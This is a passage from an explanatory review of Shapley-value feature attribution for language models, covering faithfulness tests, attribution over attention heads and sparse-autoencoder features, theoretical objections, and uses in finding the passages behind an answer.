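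For free-form answers, one must also choose what to measure. One option is the probability that the model gives the original answer word for word after each shortened prompt, but this counts a paraphrase as a change. Horovicz and Goldshmidt let the model write a new answer and compare its vocabulary with that of the original. Naudot and colleagues compare the two answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Both comparisons can miss a decisive difference, since "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" share nearly all their words. Scoring one specific claim, such as whether the answer calls the drug safe, avoids both problems.

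Enouen and colleagues treat each possible answer as a candidate in an election and count only the increases in its probability. In the film review, "good" gets a score of 0.20 for the positive verdict and 0.15 for the negative one. These scores show both effects, which cancel in the ordinary score, but they don't satisfy efficiency.

Random sampling of answers also breaks efficiency, because the same coalition can have different values in different parts of the calculation. Naudot and colleagues restore efficiency by storing the first answer for each coalition and reusing it, but they warn that this makes the model look more predictable than it is. Averaging several answers per coalition reduces the noise but doesn't guarantee that the scores add up.

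### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does. Kang et al. and Butler et al. measure this by hiding random sets of words and checking how well the explanation predicts the model's output. Their measure, R², is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always predicting the average output.

In the film example, starting from 0.5 and adding the Shapley values of the words present gives an R² of 0.25. The best additive model has the same word scores but reaches 0.63 because it uses a better starting point. Shapley values have to match the output for the full text and for no text, but the axioms don't require them to predict the output when only some of the words are present. This helps to explain why, in tests by Kang and colleagues, Shapley scores had an R² below zero and did worse than LASSO, an additive regression that sets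 small effects to zero.

Adding interactions improved the predictions further. ProxySPEX was 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average across four datasets of film reviews, questions about documents, and captioned images. When Butler and colleagues removed the inputs that each method ranked as most influential, the output also changed more with ProxySPEX's ranking.

R² in these results mostly measures the model's behaviour on badly damaged text, because a random mask hides about half the words on average. But a user usually wants to know how the model behaves on the complete text and on small changes to it.

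Deletion and sufficiency tests address that question more directly. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring words and checks for a large change in the output, while a sufficiency test keeps only those words and checks for a small change. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) used both tests to evaluate several methods on six language models, but with only seven prompts. Such tests favour methods that remove words the same way the test does.

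Horovicz and Goldshmidt ran a weaker test. They inserted random words into prompts and checked whether the original words scored higher. The average gap between original and inserted words was 0.033 with TokenSHAP and 0.017 with randomly assigned scores. Random scores don't depend on which words were inserted, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap may be noise.

Comparing an explanation with human annotations is a different test, because a model may use evidence that people wouldn't. Kang and colleagues used HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several sentences, which annotators have marked. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between the three marked sentences.

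### Layers, heads and internal features

The same calculation works when the players are parts of the model. Butler and colleagues switched off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by setting their output to zero, and used accuracy on history questions as the value. They did this separately for early, middle and late groups of three layers. Keeping the heads ProxySPEX selected gave higher accuracy on new questions than keeping those LASSO selected or the best of 5,000 random selections.

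Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in the later layers. These heads work in parallel without exchanging information, so an interaction between them means only that their effects on accuracy don't add up. Setting a head to zero also puts the model in a state that rarely occurs in normal use, much as deleting a word can produce an unnatural sentence.

A 2024 analysis by Zhang and colleagues, described by Sun and colleagues, compared whole layers and found that earlier ones have more influence on the output. An early layer's output passes through every later layer, so removing it disrupts more of the computation. A high influence score therefore doesn't show that a layer performs the step a researcher is interested in.

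*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared Shapley-based scores with the effects of direct changes inside a model. It covered 116 features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The size of a feature's score had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of its effect, but the correlation for the direction of the effect was close to zero. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. On this evidence, Shapley scores can help researchers choose which features to examine first, but they are a poor guide to what changing a feature would do.

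### Objections and replies

Kumar and colleagues argue that the axioms are better suited to dividing money than to explaining a model. Additivity is the least natural of them, because adding two games has no obvious meaning for someone who wants to understand one prediction. In their example, a model multiplies several independent inputs, each with an average of zero. Every input gets an equal share of the output, even if one is far larger than the rest.

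They also show that a positive Shapley value doesn't mean that raising the input would raise the output. Suppose a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x is 1 for this person and 0 on average in the population. The Shapley value of x is positive, but the score is already at its maximum, so any change to x would lower it.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general result. It covers every method whose scores add up to the output's difference from a baseline and which scores each input by its own function when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. These scores depend partly on how the model behaves far from the example. If the class of possible models is rich enough, an input can be given any score by changing the model's behaviour elsewhere while keeping its behaviour near the example fixed. In the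 worst case, someone who sees only the score can do no better than guess whether raising the input would raise the output, or whether the output depends on that input at all.

Shapley-based scores were also close to random guessing on both questions for ordinary trained networks, not just specially constructed models, across eight datasets of tables and images. Simple gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change in an input, did better on some of the tables but not on the images.

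The theorem concerns inputs that can take many values, so it applies to the question of what would happen if another word replaced "good". A user can still find out what happens without the word by making one model call. In the example, removing "good" raises the probability of a positive verdict from 0.1 to 0.4, although the word's score is positive. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test, in which users decide exactly what they want to know and then query the model repeatedly.

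Shapley values can also conflict with a logical definition of relevance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values are enough to fix the prediction. It shows that a relevant input can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, an irrelevant input can score higher than a relevant one.

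An input can get a nonzero score even when it is irrelevant to the output. Suppose a site recommends a film if it is funny or short, and all four combinations are equally common. A funny film is recommended whatever its length, so the length of a long, funny film is irrelevant. But learning that the film is long before learning that it is funny lowers the chance of a recommendation from 75% to 50%. Learning the length second changes nothing, so the average over both orders gives the length a score of −0.125. This score correctly describes an average change in expectation, but it misleads a reader who wants to know what was needed for the recommendation.

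Defenders of Shapley values have replied by narrowing the claim or changing what counts as a player. *Shapley in Context* (2026) shows that a version with a fixed baseline preserves several principles that experts expect of financial text. These principles mostly concern effects that always go in one direction, so the defence doesn't extend to words like "good" after "not". *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) accepts part of the criticism and proves that when inputs are correlated, scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions, while scores for groups of inputs can succeed. In the film review, treating "not good" as one player gives it the whole effect of −0.4.

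### From a score to a conclusion

Finding the passage behind an answer is one of the better uses of Shapley scores, because passages are few enough to test properly and removing one leaves readable text. Enouen and colleagues used passage scores to reorder search results for a question-answering system. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, a summary measure of how early the relevant passages appeared rose from 84.2 to 88.5. The model's attention weights, which take much less computation, reached 88.4. On a second dataset with human relevance labels, the Shapley scores lowered the measure from 80.2 to 77.3. Enouen and colleagues attribute this to incomplete labels, and the scores improved the ranking when the team added labels generated with a model.

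Users should test a high score directly, either by deleting the passage and asking again or by changing a fact in it and checking whether the answer changes to match. Passages that repeat the same fact need to be deleted together. If either of two copies is enough to produce the answer, deleting only one has no effect, even though each has a Shapley value of half the total.

The scores can also suggest why a model made a mistake. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92% of the time when asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. Shapley values highlighted the two appearances of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both appearances of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the problem. Rewriting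 the problem without its usual vocabulary would test that explanation.

Shapley values and interactions don't reveal how the model computes its answer. One classifier might apply a general rule that "not" reverses the next adjective, while another has memorised the output for each of the eight combinations of "not", "good" and "film". If the two classifiers give the same outputs for all eight, every Shapley value and interaction is the same too. Butler and colleagues therefore present their method as a way to find which combinations of inputs matter, before further research into how the model uses them. To tell the two classifiers apart, a researcher would have to test them on new words or look inside the models.
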